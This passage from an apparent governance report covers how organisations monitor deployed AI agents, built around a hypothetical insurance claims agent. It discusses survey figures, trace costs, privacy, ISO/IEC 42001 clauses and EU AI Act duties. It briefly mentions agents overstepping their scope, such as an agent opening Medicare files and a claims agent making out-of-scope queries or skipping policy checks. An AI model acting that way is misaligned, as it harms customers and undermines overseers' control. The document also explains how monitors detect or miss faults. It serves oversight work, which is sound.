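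Participants were unsure what to do after an alarm, and asked who should fix a fault and who had the authority to act on one. A survey for Cisco, which owns the monitoring company Splunk, suggests that this confusion is common. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026), 38% of the 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff who responded said their organisation had not clearly defined who was responsible for monitoring AI, and 42% said the main challenge was that another team was responsible.

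### What the surveys count

In the software industry, "telemetry" is the data a system emits, and "observability" is the practice of using those data to work out what the system is doing. New Relic, which sells observability software, surveyed 2,575 IT and engineering staff worldwide. New Relic's *Announcing the 2026 Observability Forecast* (Young, 2026) reports that a quarter of organisations run agents in production with no monitoring. The business site Under30CEO gives more figures from the survey, including some for its 278 respondents in financial services.

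Other vendors have published related figures. Dynatrace's *New Global Report Finds Enterprises Hitting Agentic AI Inflection Point* covers 919 senior leaders responsible for agent projects. Elastic asked about the observability of applications built on language models. IT-Online's *Avoid the hidden costs of AI agents* (2026) gives further results from the Cisco survey.

| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
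|---|---|---|
| New Relic, all sectors | Monitor agentic systems | 44% |
| New Relic, finance | Monitor agentic systems | 38% |
| New Relic, finance | Run agents with no monitoring | 22% |
| Dynatrace | Check agents by monitoring for drift or anomalies | 41% |
| Cisco | Call monitoring AI a priority | 87% |
| Cisco | Cannot measure things such as the quality of a model's answers | 56% |
| Elastic | Plan, are building or have finished observability for language models | 85% |
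| Elastic | Have finished it | 8% |

The figures for monitoring already in place range from 8% to 44%, mostly because the survey questions differed. An organisation that records its agent's response times might count as having monitoring in New Relic's survey but not as having completed it in Elastic's. Dynatrace's 41% is the closest to a measure of behavioural monitoring, but about half of the projects in its survey were still pilots or proofs of concept.

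Finance firms may report less monitoring than other sectors simply because fewer of them have agents. Suppose that every organisation with agents in production either monitors them or runs them unmonitored, but not both. Then 60% of finance respondents have such agents (38% monitored and 22% unmonitored), compared with 69% of all respondents (44% and 25%). Among respondents with agents, about 37% in finance run them unmonitored, almost the same as the 36% overall. With only 278 finance respondents, each finance figure also has a margin of error of five or six percentage points, even if the sample was random.

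Under30CEO also reports that 75% of finance respondents expect to monitor their agents within a year. In January, New Relic's *$1.8 Million Per Hour* (2026) reported that half of financial services companies used AI monitoring, while the newer survey puts the share that monitor AI applications at 42%. The company may have changed the question, or the samples may differ, but the figures do not show rapid growth, which gives some reason to doubt the respondents' expectation.

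Under30CEO attributes finance firms' fewer and shorter outages to better visibility. In the survey, 30% of finance respondents reported a serious outage at least weekly, compared with 36% overall, and they found problems faster. But finance firms monitored AI less than other firms did, so the comparison can't show that monitoring agents reduces outages. Banks also have other reasons to invest in reliable systems.

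All these companies sell monitoring software and benefit if customers believe they have too little of it. New Relic worked with a research firm, Enterprise Technology Research, but still has an interest in the result. An independent adoption rate is hard to find, and NIST's report does not give one. The nearest comparison is between figures on human involvement. Dynatrace's respondents reported that people verify 69% of agents' decisions, and Anthropic's analysis of its customers' tool calls put human involvement at no more than 73%. These figures measure different things, and Anthropic sells agents, but its analysis used records of what agents did rather than what managers believed. Dynatrace's 69% is also hard to reconcile with its finding that only 47% of respondents listed human review among their ways of checking agents. Both can be true only if the organisations that review outputs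 account for most of the agents' decisions, or if respondents counted verification more loosely than review.

### The cost of keeping traces

The money spent on monitoring goes to storing traces, running software to check them, and paying people to investigate what the software finds. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that it would be impractically expensive for a bank to retain and process logs of every model call, reasoning step and tool call made by its customer-onboarding agents.

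Storage alone would be cheap for the claims agent. If a trace contains 6,000 tokens at about four bytes each, 400 claims a day produce almost 10 megabytes, or 3.5 gigabytes a year. An agent usually resends its whole history to the model at each step, so if the history grows evenly over twelve calls and the log needlessly keeps every copy, the total is 6.5 times as large, or about 23 gigabytes. Three two-megabyte photographs per claim would add nearly 900 gigabytes a year, unless the insurer stores each one once with the claim file and records only a reference to it in the trace.

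The bill is higher when a monitoring service charges for every gigabyte it takes in and indexes. In the Cisco survey, according to IT-Online, 57% of respondents said that their telemetry had cost more than the infrastructure it monitored, and 60% said that unexpected bills strained operations more than high but steady ones. *AI agents drive up telemetry costs, complicate network observability* (Dubie, 2026) connects these costs with the spread of agents, but the 57% covers telemetry from all kinds of software, so it does not show what monitoring an agent costs. Grafana Labs' *The State of Observability, 2026* (2026) found that 78% of 300 IT decision-makers had increased their observability budgets in the past year, and 49% cited higher vendor prices as a cause.

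### The cost of checking and reviewing them

Software can count tool calls or compare payment amounts for almost nothing, but having a second model read the agent's output costs more. Srikumar and Nguyen report that such checks can add over 20% to the cost of running a model. Their figure describes Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which look for policy violations in a model's outputs rather than drift in an agent's behaviour. It is also out of date, because Anthropic has reduced the classifiers' overhead from 23% to about 1%.

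Anthropic did this by running a light check on all traffic and saving the expensive analysis for the small part that the light check flags. The overhead is then

overhead = cost of light check + flagged share × cost of full check

If the light check adds 0.5% to inference costs, the full check would add 23% if run on all traffic, and the light check flags 2% of traffic, the total added cost is just under 1%. If it flags 20%, the total rises to about 5%. This arrangement can also miss more faults than running the full check on everything, because the full check runs only on traffic the light check flags. If the light check catches 80% of faults and the full check detects 90% of those, the combination catches 72%.

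The reduction to 1% may not apply to agents, because their misconduct can be spread over a long series of actions. OpenAI's monitoring of all tool use by its Astra models adds an estimated 20%. Rao and colleagues also cite a prediction that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", which means using a slightly weaker or more expensive model because its behaviour is easier to monitor.

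Human review is probably the largest cost for the claims agent. Suppose that 0.3% of its decisions are wrong, and that an automated check catches 90% of these but also flags 2% of the correct ones. Of 400 claims a day, the check would flag about nine, of which only about one would be a real mistake. At ten minutes each, the nine alerts would take a handler an hour and a half. At €50 an hour, that costs €525 a week, which the insurer would recover by stopping four wrongful payments of €150 each. An agent that handled a hundred times as many claims would need about 19 reviewers working eight hours a day to handle the alerts.

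Monitoring requires staff with the right knowledge, not just more staff. Srikumar and Nguyen say that a reviewer may have to decide whether an agent made a defensible judgement or a discriminatory one, which takes expertise in the business. They add that 71% of staff in security operations centres, who do similar work, experience burnout. Participants in the NIST workshops also had difficulty hiring experts or training existing employees. They said that some organisations avoid monitoring because of the cost, and that customers have little incentive to pay extra for it.

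### What traces reveal about people

A trace of one insurance claim may contain a customer's name, bank details, photographs of the inside of a home, and an account of an injury. Participants in the NIST workshops asked how they could check a system's reliability from its logs without invading users' privacy. Removing names is not always enough. Rao and colleagues cite Chan and colleagues' warning that the timestamps and details of an agent's activities could let an outsider identify its user, even if the agent's identifier reveals nothing about them. If the log records a claim for a kitchen fire at a certain time in a small town, a neighbour could probably guess who made the claim.

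Traces also record employees' work. The time between a draft's arrival and its approval helps the insurer check whether handlers still read the drafts, but it also shows how fast each handler works and when each takes a break. If a manager used these data to rank staff, the data would become less reliable, because handlers could leave a draft open for a minute before approving it unread. Handlers might also move some work to personal AI accounts, where nobody could monitor it. The insurer could report approval times only for whole teams, but then it would not find the one handler who approves everything. As a compromise, it could examine individual records only after an alarm, under rules that the staff know in advance.

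The insurer has four main ways to limit what it keeps, and each makes some faults harder to detect.

*Sampling* keeps only some of the traces, so it suits recurring faults better than single disasters, though even recurring faults take longer to find. If the insurer keeps one claim in ten, the earlier test on whole claims, which needed about 340 claims to detect a doubling of out-of-scope queries, would take eight and a half days instead of 20 hours. The insurer should sample whole claims rather than individual tool calls, because sampling one call in ten gives only a 1% chance of keeping both the policy check and the payment from the same claim. It could also keep every trace with a large payment and sample the rest.

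*Aggregation* replaces traces with totals, such as the number of payments per day. Rao and colleagues mention tools that publish only combined results about users, and cite a source that describes the problem as a trade-off between privacy and granularity. Totals can show that refusals have doubled, but not that five payments went to the same account or that paid claims were missing a policy check. A rule against reporting small groups can also hide information. If bicycle thefts make up 2% of claims, or eight a day, a minimum group size of ten would hide them until the insurer combined several days of claims.

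*Redaction* removes or masks identifying details. If the insurer blanks out every customer number, it can no longer tell whether the agent opened the right customer's file. If it instead replaces each number with the same code throughout the log, an analyst can see a mismatch without learning who the customers are. Someone still has to protect the key that links codes to customers. Free text is harder to redact. Rao and colleagues cite a study of chatbot conversations in which automatic detectors missed most of the sensitive information in sexual stories.

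*Limits on retention* require traces to be deleted after a set time. With a 30-day limit, the insurer would still have the trace if a customer complained after three weeks. But it could not investigate a case like the one in Australia, where OpenAI learned only after six weeks or more that its agent had opened Medicare files. It would also have lost the early traces of a slow drift over 20 weeks. The insurer could delete the text and keep the daily scores for years, which would preserve long-term comparisons for signals it had already chosen, but it could not calculate new signals from the deleted text.

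These measures work better if the insurer calculates the signals that depend on sensitive data before removing that data. Software could compare the customer on the claim with the customer in each query, record whether they match as a 1 or a 0, and then delete the names. Srikumar and Nguyen similarly want a shared trace format with privacy rules built in from the start, including who may read a trace and how long it is kept.

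### Whether deployment should wait

The quarter or so of organisations that appear to run agents without monitoring could either stop until they have it or decide which agents need it most. The argument for stopping is that an organisation without monitoring does not know what its agent is doing, so it cannot know that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI, for example, suspended internal use of its long-running model until it had built a better monitor. One participant in the NIST workshops wanted to be sure they could monitor vendors' new features before deploying them. Some businesses already seem to be waiting, since 51% of Dynatrace's respondents named the difficulty of managing and monitoring agents at scale as a main barrier to production. Under30CEO recommends the milder condition of pausing any agent without a clear owner until it has one.

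Keeping the claims agent switched off until it can be monitored also does harm, because customers wait longer for their money and the handlers who replace it make mistakes too. For an agent that summarises meetings, the delay would prevent very little harm. Srikumar and Nguyen therefore want organisations to match monitoring to the risk of each use, and complain that engineering budgets currently decide how much is done. They also note that monitoring costs more when organisations build it after a breach, which is a reason to build it before deployment wherever a breach would be serious. Rao and colleagues leave open whether monitoring should depend on risk.

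The survey figures do not show what the unmonitored agents do, so it is unclear how urgent the gap is. A quarter of organisations is an alarming share if most of these agents approve refunds or edit customer records, but not if most of them summarise meetings.

Scaling monitoring to risk is the better general rule, but for a high-risk agent it has the same result as waiting. It also depends on an organisation's estimate of the risk, which can go out of date as soon as an engineer gives the meeting agent access to e-mail. The insurer could also deploy the claims agent partially, letting it draft decisions while handlers make every payment, and allow automatic payments only once alarms reach somebody who can stop the payments, including on a Friday evening.

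## Where monitoring sits in ISO/IEC 42001

Participants in the NIST workshops complained that they had no agreed standard to monitor against. ISO/IEC 42001:2023 only partly fills this gap. It is a management system standard, so it sets requirements for how an organisation runs its processes, not for how a product performs. An insurer that follows it must decide what to monitor, keep records and correct what goes wrong, but the standard contains no baselines or alarm thresholds.

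The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the standard in December 2023. India adopted the text unchanged, as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). Clauses 4 to 10 set out the requirements. Annex A adds 38 reference controls, which are measures for treating risks, and Annex B gives guidance on implementing each one. The standard applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, so it covers the insurer even though a vendor supplies the model.

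Other standards give more detail on particular subjects. ISO/IEC 22989 defines the vocabulary and is the only one whose content forms part of ISO/IEC 42001's requirements. ISO/IEC 5338 describes the processes in an AI system's life cycle, and ISO/IEC 42005 covers impact assessment. ISO/IEC 42006 is for the bodies that audit and certify organisations, so the insurer's certifier has to follow it but the insurer does not.

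### The cycle of requirements

The requirements follow a cycle that ISO calls Plan-Do-Check-Act. In the planning stage (Clause 6), the insurer writes criteria for acceptable risk, assesses the risks of its claims agent and chooses controls to treat them. It also sets objectives for its use of AI, such as a maximum rate of wrongful refusals. It must make these objectives measurable where practicable and monitor its progress towards them.

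Clause 6.3 requires organisations to plan changes to the management system, such as a new procedure for approving agents. Changes to the agent itself come under Clause 8.1, which requires the insurer to control planned changes and review the consequences of unintended ones. From the insurer's side, a change is unintended if a vendor replaces a model without telling it or if the agent drifts because of its memory. The insurer can review such changes only if it finds out about them, which gives it a reason to monitor the agent.

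The insurer must also repeat two assessments at planned intervals or when there are significant changes. A risk assessment is due when such changes "are proposed or occur" (Clause 8.2). An impact assessment, which examines what the agent could do to individuals, groups and societies, is due when they "are proposed to occur" (Clause 8.4). Read literally, a change that has already happened triggers a new risk assessment but not a new impact assessment. This may be a drafting error, but it matters for monitoring, which mostly discovers changes that have already happened.

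Clause 9.1 deals directly with monitoring and requires the insurer to determine what to monitor and measure, which methods will give valid results, and when to measure and analyse. The insurer must also keep evidence of the results. Internal audits (Clause 9.2) then check whether the insurer follows the standard and its own rules. The auditors have to be impartial, so the team that set the drift alarm should not audit it. In the management review (Clause 9.3), top management examines trends in faults, monitoring results and audit findings, and decides what to change.

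Clause 10.2 applies when the insurer has failed to meet a requirement, which the standard calls a nonconformity. The insurer must correct the fault, deal with its consequences, look for its cause and for similar cases elsewhere, and later check whether the correction worked. Clause 5.3 requires top management to assign responsibilities and authority for the relevant roles. Together, these clauses address a problem raised in the NIST workshops, where participants did not know who should act on an alarm, but they do not guarantee that the assigned person will be available when one occurs.

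### What is binding and what is optional

Clauses 4 to 10 bind every organisation that claims to conform to the standard. Annex A is labelled "normative", but its introduction states that organisations need not use all 38 of its controls. The insurer first determines which controls it needs, then compares them with those in the annex to make sure it has not overlooked any. It lists the necessary controls in a statement of applicability. It may exclude a control if it justifies the exclusion in writing, for example because its risk assessment found the control unnecessary.

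Clause 9.1, the binding clause on monitoring, does not mention AI systems specifically. The standard defines monitoring as "determining the status of a system, a process or an activity". It uses "performance" for the results of both AI systems and the management system, and the last sentence of Clause 9.1 requires only an evaluation of the management system. An insurer could therefore try to satisfy the clause by counting overdue risk assessments and untrained employees, without examining any claims. Control A.6.2.6 covers monitoring of the AI system, but the insurer may exclude it.

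Even for an insurer that adopts A.6.2.6, monitoring is recommended, not required. The insurer must define and document what the system needs for its ongoing operation, and "at the minimum, this should include system and performance monitoring". ISO uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

Other clauses make it hard to leave a risky agent unmonitored. If the insurer's risk assessment identifies drift as a serious risk, the insurer must determine what controls are needed to treat it. Clause 8.1 then requires the insurer to implement the controls that concern operation and monitor whether they work. An auditor could reasonably ask why an agent that pays out money does not need monitoring. However, this protection depends on the risk assessment, and an insurer that never considers drift will not identify it as a risk to treat.

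The insurer also chooses how often to monitor. If it analyses the agent's traces once every 30 days, the earlier example of two harmful calls an hour could produce up to 1,440 such calls between reviews, even though the insurer kept to its own schedule. An auditor could question whether this interval fits the insurer's risk criteria, but the standard sets no maximum. A fixed interval would be hard to write because the same clause has to suit both a claims agent and a tool that summarises meetings.

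### The life-cycle controls

The table lists the controls most directly relevant to monitoring a deployed agent. Their numbers and descriptions follow the Bureau of Indian Standards edition.

| Control | What an organisation that adopts it must do | Example for the claims agent |
|---|---|---|
| A.6.2.4 Verification and validation | Define and document tests, with criteria for their use | Run 1,000 old claims and set a maximum error rate |
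| A.6.2.5 Deployment | Document a deployment plan and meet the requirements before release | Allow payments only after the tests and a manager's approval |
| A.6.2.6 Operation and monitoring | Define and document what ongoing operation needs | List the signals, thresholds, repairs and updates |
| A.6.2.8 Event logs | Decide when to keep logs, at least while the system is in use | Keep a trace of each claim |
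| A.8.3 External reporting | Let interested parties report adverse impacts | Give customers a way to report a wrongful refusal |
| A.8.4 Communication of incidents | Plan how to tell users about incidents | Decide who informs the handlers, and how soon |
| A.9.4 Intended use | Ensure that use matches the intended purpose and documentation | Check that nobody uses the agent for injury claims |
| A.10.3 Suppliers | Establish a process for keeping suppliers' services in line with its own approach | Require the vendor to announce model changes |

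Some secondary sources misnumber these controls. Open Security Architecture's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, for example, lists A.2.4 as the monitoring, measurement and review of AI systems, but A.2.4 in the standard is the review of the AI policy. An insurer that relied on this list could present a policy review as evidence that it monitors its agent. NIST's comparison of the final draft with its AI Risk Management Framework uses the correct number, B.6.2.6, for the guidance on operation and monitoring.

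That guidance comes closest to describing behavioural monitoring. It suggests checking for errors and failures, and whether the system performs as expected on real data. It also says that performance can change without further training, usually because the data have changed, and that monitoring can reveal a need for retraining. The insurer does not control the training of its rented model, so it would probably have to change the agent's instructions or tools, or ask the vendor for help.

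The guidance also recommends considering how well existing processes without AI perform. This comparison would help identify a baseline that was bad from the start. If human handlers wrongly refuse 1% of claims and the agent wrongly refuses 3%, the insurer should investigate even if the agent's rate has never changed.

One measure in the guidance shows why the choice of metric matters. The F1 score combines two kinds of error in a single number. Applied to the agent's drafts before a handler reviews them, it is

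F1 = 2 × correct refusals / (2 × correct refusals + wrongful refusals + wrongful approvals)

Suppose 40 of a day's 400 claims should be refused. If the agent wrongly refuses four claims and wrongly approves four, its F1 score is 0.90 (72/80). If it wrongly refuses eight and wrongly approves none, its score is 0.91 (80/88). A shift towards refusing valid claims would therefore look like a slight improvement. The guidance presents F1 as suitable only if the organisation has assessed the impact of both errors, and this insurer would do better to track the two errors separately.

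The guidance on event logs covers less than an agent requires. It suggests recording the time of each use, the data processed and any outputs outside the intended range. Such a log could show that the agent processed a water-damage claim at 10:14, but not that it skipped the policy check before paying. The insurer should log every tool call, but A.6.2.8 does not specifically require it. The control also does not set a retention period, which depends on the system's intended use, the organisation's policies and the law.

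The guidance recommends that organisations consider how much ongoing monitoring each supplier needs, and require corrective action if a component does not perform as intended. This is difficult if the vendor will not discuss changes to its models, so the contract has to require it to do so. Clause 8.1 separately requires organisations to control relevant products and services from external providers, so excluding the supplier control, A.10.3, would not remove the problem.

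### From an alarm to a corrective action

Suppose the insurer's monitoring system checks each completed claim for out-of-scope queries, which occur in 4.8% of claims at baseline. At 22:00 on Monday, the vendor replaces the model without notice, and the rate doubles to 9.6%. The system raises an alarm about 20 hours later, at 18:00 on Tuesday. By then the agent has processed about 340 claims, about 33 of which contain an out-of-scope query.

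The alarm alone does not prove a nonconformity. But if the insurer had set a limit of 6% of claims in advance and an investigation confirmed that the agent exceeded it, the insurer would have failed to meet its own requirement. Without a written limit, staff might disagree about whether anything had gone wrong. In either case, the insurer must review the consequences of the unintended change.

At 18:40, the duty manager withdraws the agent's permission to make payments, and handlers take over. The response delay for payments is therefore 40 minutes. On Wednesday morning, a responder runs the fixed set of test claims and finds that those results have changed too. The responder asks the vendor, which confirms that it replaced the model. Handlers then check the 33 affected claims, correct any wrong payments and report the improper access to the insurer's privacy team.

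The insurer next has to decide whether this was a significant change, because a significant change requires a new risk assessment before the next scheduled one. The standard does not define "significant". If whoever is on duty decides, they may be tempted to call a change minor on a busy day. A written rule would be more reliable, such as treating any new model, new permission or lasting doubling of a signal as significant.

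Under that rule, the insurer reassesses the risk and concludes that the agent's more frequent access to strangers' files is unacceptable. It also repeats the impact assessment, although a literal reading of Clause 8.4 would not require this. It then restricts the database tool to policies connected with the claim, because another model might not follow a firmer instruction to stay within the claim. Management approves this plan and accepts the remaining risk, such as a wrong connection in the database.

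The restriction also changes what the insurer has to measure. Because the tool now refuses out-of-scope queries, a count of successful ones would fall to zero even if the agent kept attempting them. The insurer should count the refused attempts instead. It should also check whether the tool blocks legitimate queries, such as one about a spouse's policy that covers the same home.

Before the agent can make payments again, it has to pass the test claims and the insurer has to record a new baseline. This takes ten days, or about 4,000 claims, during which handlers make every payment. The standard does not mention behavioural baselines, but comparing the new model with the old model's behaviour would be unlikely to give the valid results required by Clause 9.1. The insurer also keeps the old baseline for long-term comparisons. Four weeks after payments resume, somebody checks whether the correction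 has worked.

An auditor could later follow the case through these records:

| Stage | Part of the standard | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Clause 9.1 | Chosen signal, threshold, old baseline and time of the alarm |
| First response | Clauses 8.1 and 10.2 | Who withdrew the payment permission, and when |
| Decision on significance | Clause 8.2 | The written rule and the reason it applied |
| New assessments | Clauses 8.2 and 8.4 | Both assessments, with dates |
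| Treatment | Clauses 6.1.3 and 8.3 | Plan, management's approval and any change to the statement of applicability |
| Return to service | Controls A.6.2.4 and A.6.2.5 | Test results and the approval to resume payments |
| New baseline | Clause 9.1 | Period covered, and who approved the agent's behaviour in it |
| Check on the correction | Clause 10.2 | Results after four weeks |
| Management review | Clause 9.3 | Trend in alarms and any decision about the vendor |

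These records are useful only if nobody can alter them undetected. Clause 7.5.3 says organisations must protect the documents required by the standard or the management system, including from loss of integrity. This is another reason to keep the agent's traces where the agent cannot edit them.

### What a certificate proves

An insurer can follow the standard without a certificate, but many customers will want outside confirmation. Accredited bodies issue the certificates, which typically last three years, with annual surveillance audits (Dhiman, 2026, *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*). A certificate shows that the organisation's management system met the requirements, as far as the auditors could tell from the evidence they examined, but not that the claims agent makes correct decisions.

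ISO/IEC 42001 sets no common limit on how often an agent may make mistakes. Two insurers could both be certified even if one allowed its agent to wrongly refuse 1% of claims and the other allowed 5%. Each would need to justify its limit under its own risk criteria, monitor its agent and correct any breach. A customer who wants to know how often an agent makes mistakes therefore has to ask for the monitoring results as well as the certificate.

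The certificate may not cover the agent in question, because the organisation sets the boundaries of its management system under Clause 4.3. An insurer, for example, could include its fraud-detection model and leave out its claims agent. The organisation must consider its circumstances and the needs of interested parties when it sets the scope, but a customer should still read the scope before relying on the certificate.

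Certifying the agent's conduct instead would also be a problem, since the agent could change the day after the test. A sound process for finding and correcting changes stays useful after the model is replaced. But the auditor has to examine how that process works in practice, not only whether the insurer has a procedure for it. The auditor could, for example, select several past alarms and trace each from the first signal to the final check.

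This method can miss neglected alarms if the sample is small. If the monitoring system raised 24 alarms during the year and staff ignored three, an auditor who picked five at random would have about a 52% chance of including at least one of the three. The auditor could do better by asking for the response times for all 24 alarms, then examining the slowest.

The insurer's own monitoring is meant to detect drift, and the annual outside audit checks whether that monitoring works. If the insurer relied on the audit to detect drift, a fault could begin just after one audit and the agent could process about 146,000 claims before the next. The annual schedule also matters if the monitoring fails. An alarm that stopped working the day after an audit might go unnoticed for a year, unless the insurer tests its alarms or an internal audit finds the failure.

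### A general standard applied to agents

The standard was published before businesses began to use agents widely, and it does not mention AI agents or tool calls. Under Control A.4.4, organisations document "tooling resources", but the guidance uses this term for things such as algorithms, models and evaluation methods, not for functions an agent calls, such as a payment function. Dhiman compares ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the EU AI Act, and sees a widening gap between agentic AI and all three.

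The general wording covers some of what matters for agents. Annex C lists performance drift and the level of automation among the possible sources of risk, and the introduction warns that systems which learn continuously can change their behaviour in use. The guidance on responsible use suggests having human reviewers with the authority to override an AI system's decisions. The insurer can still apply the standard to an agent, and Clause 6.1.3 requires the insurer to consider whether it needs controls beyond those in Annex A.

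The insurer would have to write several such controls itself. They might include a list of permitted tools, a limit on the agent's payments, a record of every tool call and a rule for halting the agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) offers one model for the record. Its "decision–action lineage" links the source data, the agent's decision, its action and the effect of that action, with a separate entry whenever one agent hands work to another. Such a record would show the skipped policy check, which a simple event log could miss.

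An experienced organisation may welcome this freedom because it can design controls to suit its own agent. A small firm that treats Annex A as a complete checklist could believe it had covered every item and still have no record of its agent's actions. The standard states that the annex is not exhaustive, but the firm must work out for itself what is missing.

### Whose risk the standard addresses

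Some of the wording suggests that the standard protects the organisation more than the people its AI affects. In its risk assessment, the organisation has to identify risks that help or hinder it in achieving its AI objectives. If the insurer's main objective were cheaper claims handling, it might look first for the risk of overpayments, even though a wrongful refusal could leave a customer unable to repair a flooded kitchen.

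When the insurer analyses a risk, it must assess the consequences for individuals and societies as well as for itself (Clause 6.1.2). It must also carry out an impact assessment to determine how the agent's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect people outside the organisation (Clause 6.1.4), and consider the results in its risk assessment. Clause 6.1.4 sets no threshold for potential impact, although Dhiman describes the impact assessment as necessary where a system's potential impact is high.

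The standard does consider people outside the organisation, and its guidance is more specific about how they may be affected. The guidance lists fairness, accessibility and financial consequences among the possible effects on individuals, and includes the question of whether an AI system could prevent people from obtaining services such as insurance. Under these headings, the insurer could examine whether its agent refuses more claims from customers who write poorly.

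A narrower criticism is justified, because the insurer decides how much weight to give outsiders' interests. It writes the risk criteria, and its management accepts whatever risk remains. The guidance recommends consulting experts where necessary, and these may include users, but no clause requires the insurer to consult the customers affected. The insurer also decides whether to share the impact assessment results outside the company. It could find that customers who write poorly face more refusals, classify the risk as low because few of them complain, and fully document that decision even though those customers would not accept it.

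Monitoring can make such a decision harder to defend. If weekly reviews by experienced handlers show that the agent wrongly refuses 4% of claims from poor writers and 1% from other customers, management cannot rely on the small number of complaints. But the standard lets the insurer choose whether to compare the two groups. Outsiders get more protection if a regulator or a contract specifies what the insurer must measure.

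### Revisions and new work

The first edition was still current in March 2026, when the European standards body CEN approved it unchanged as a European standard. National standards bodies had until September to adopt it. European adoption does not make a certificate proof of compliance with the EU AI Act, for which European bodies have drafted a separate quality management standard, prEN 18286. ISO normally reviews a standard within five years of publication, so a review of ISO/IEC 42001 would be due by the end of 2028.

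More detailed guidance may come from other projects. The joint ISO/IEC committee on AI has started work on standards for logging (ISO/IEC 24970) and human oversight (ISO/IEC 42105) that cover AI systems in general. ISO has also registered a project to replace ISO/IEC TS 25058:2024, which provides measures of an AI system's quality. The insurer could use documents like these to choose its signals and design its logs. They would not become requirements for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate unless a revised edition of that standard included them, but the insurer could commit to following them.

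## Legal duties to monitor and public guidance for agents

ISO/IEC 42001 binds only organisations that choose to follow it or agree to do so in a contract. The EU AI Act, a binding law adopted in 2024, requires monitoring by a system's provider, which develops the system or markets it under its own name, and by its deployer, which uses it. But these duties cover only systems the Act classes as high-risk, and the claims agent is probably not one of them.

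### Whether the claims agent is high-risk

Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, point out that the EU AI Act has no separate legal category for agents and classifies them by use. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside assessment under the EU product laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. It can also be high-risk if its use appears in Annex III, which lists areas such as recruitment and credit scoring.

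The insurance entry in Annex III covers only risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. The claims agent settles household claims, so both its task and its type of insurance fall outside the entry. Nannini and colleagues' table treats a customer-service agent as high-risk once it is part of "credit/insurance decisions", which is broader than the annex. An insurer that relied on the table might take on duties that do not apply to it.

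The claims agent could become high-risk if the insurer started using its notes on customers to price their health cover, a use that falls under Annex III. The insurer's monitoring could also be high-risk, because Annex III includes AI that evaluates workers' performance. A timer that records how long handlers take to approve a draft is not an AI system, but a model that reads the traces and rates each handler could be high-risk even though the claims agent is not.

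The claims agent does fall under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. DORA requires them to have ways of promptly detecting anomalous activity in their IT systems. That would cover a break-in or a failed payment function, but perhaps not a slow rise in overpayments. Nannini and colleagues add that a company whose agent processes claims for an insurer may count as an IT supplier under DORA, which brings contractual requirements.

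### What the Act requires for a high-risk agent

Suppose the insurer builds a second agent, which reads applications for health insurance and proposes premiums. Annex III lists this use. The insurer is both provider and deployer, because it develops the agent and puts it into service for its own use. The vendor has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model. Under Article 25, the insurer and the vendor must also agree in writing on what information and help the vendor will give.

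| Article | Who | Duty | For the pricing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it records events automatically | Log each application, tool call and proposed premium |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it | Let an actuary spot anomalies, reject a premium and stop the agent |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Store traces where the agent cannot edit them |
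| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent people to oversight, monitor use and keep logs for at least six months | Name the actuaries and suspend the agent if it presents a risk |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life | Compare proposed premiums with actuaries' own |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities | Report unlawful discrimination in premiums |

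The logging duty is more specific than the event-log control in ISO/IEC 42001. Article 12 requires the logs to help identify situations that could lead to a risk or to a "substantial modification" of the system, and to support monitoring by both the provider and the deployer. A log that recorded only the time of each application would be unlikely to meet these requirements. Six months of logs would cover the 20-week drift in the earlier example, but not drift over a year. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the retention period.

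Article 26 requires the deployer to give its overseers the necessary competence, training and authority. This addresses part of the Friday-evening problem, in which staff see a fault but nobody has the authority to stop the agent. However, the article does not require anyone to be on duty at that hour. A deployer that is a financial institution can satisfy the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in EU financial law. The insurer cannot satisfy its provider duties of post-market monitoring and incident reporting this way, because Article 17 explicitly excludes them from that concession.

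In post-market monitoring, a provider collects and reviews experience from a system's use to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, reproduces this definition beside Article 72 in its annotated copy of the Act. The provider must collect data "actively and systematically", so waiting for complaints is not enough. The article sets no maximum interval between reviews or maximum detection delay. It requires a monitoring system proportionate to the technology and its risks, which leaves the insurer to justify its own schedule.

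The provider must also write a monitoring plan as part of the technical documentation, which Article 11 requires before the system goes on the market or into service. A provider therefore needs both the logging function and the plan before deployment, which makes the Act the clearest example of monitoring as a legal precondition. The plan can still be inadequate, and for most uses in Annex III the provider assesses its own compliance.

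Incident reports depend on what monitoring reveals. Under Article 73, a provider generally has to report a serious incident immediately after establishing a link with its system, and within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for the most disruptive incidents. If the pricing agent began charging one ethnic group more on 1 March and the insurer discovered this on 1 June, the report would be due by 16 June. The deadline does not penalise slow detection, so the pressure to detect faults sooner has to come from Article 72.

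### The new dates

The EU postponed the high-risk duties in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Dhiman says the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Older pages that give 2 August 2026 as the date for the pricing agent are out of date.

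The European Commission's *Article 72*, which shows the law as amended on 27 July 2026, still requires providers of high-risk systems to establish a post-market monitoring system. The original article also told the Commission to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan. In its Omnibus proposal, the Commission dropped this harmonised template to give providers more flexibility. A more flexible format affects how the insurer writes its plan, but the insurer must still monitor.

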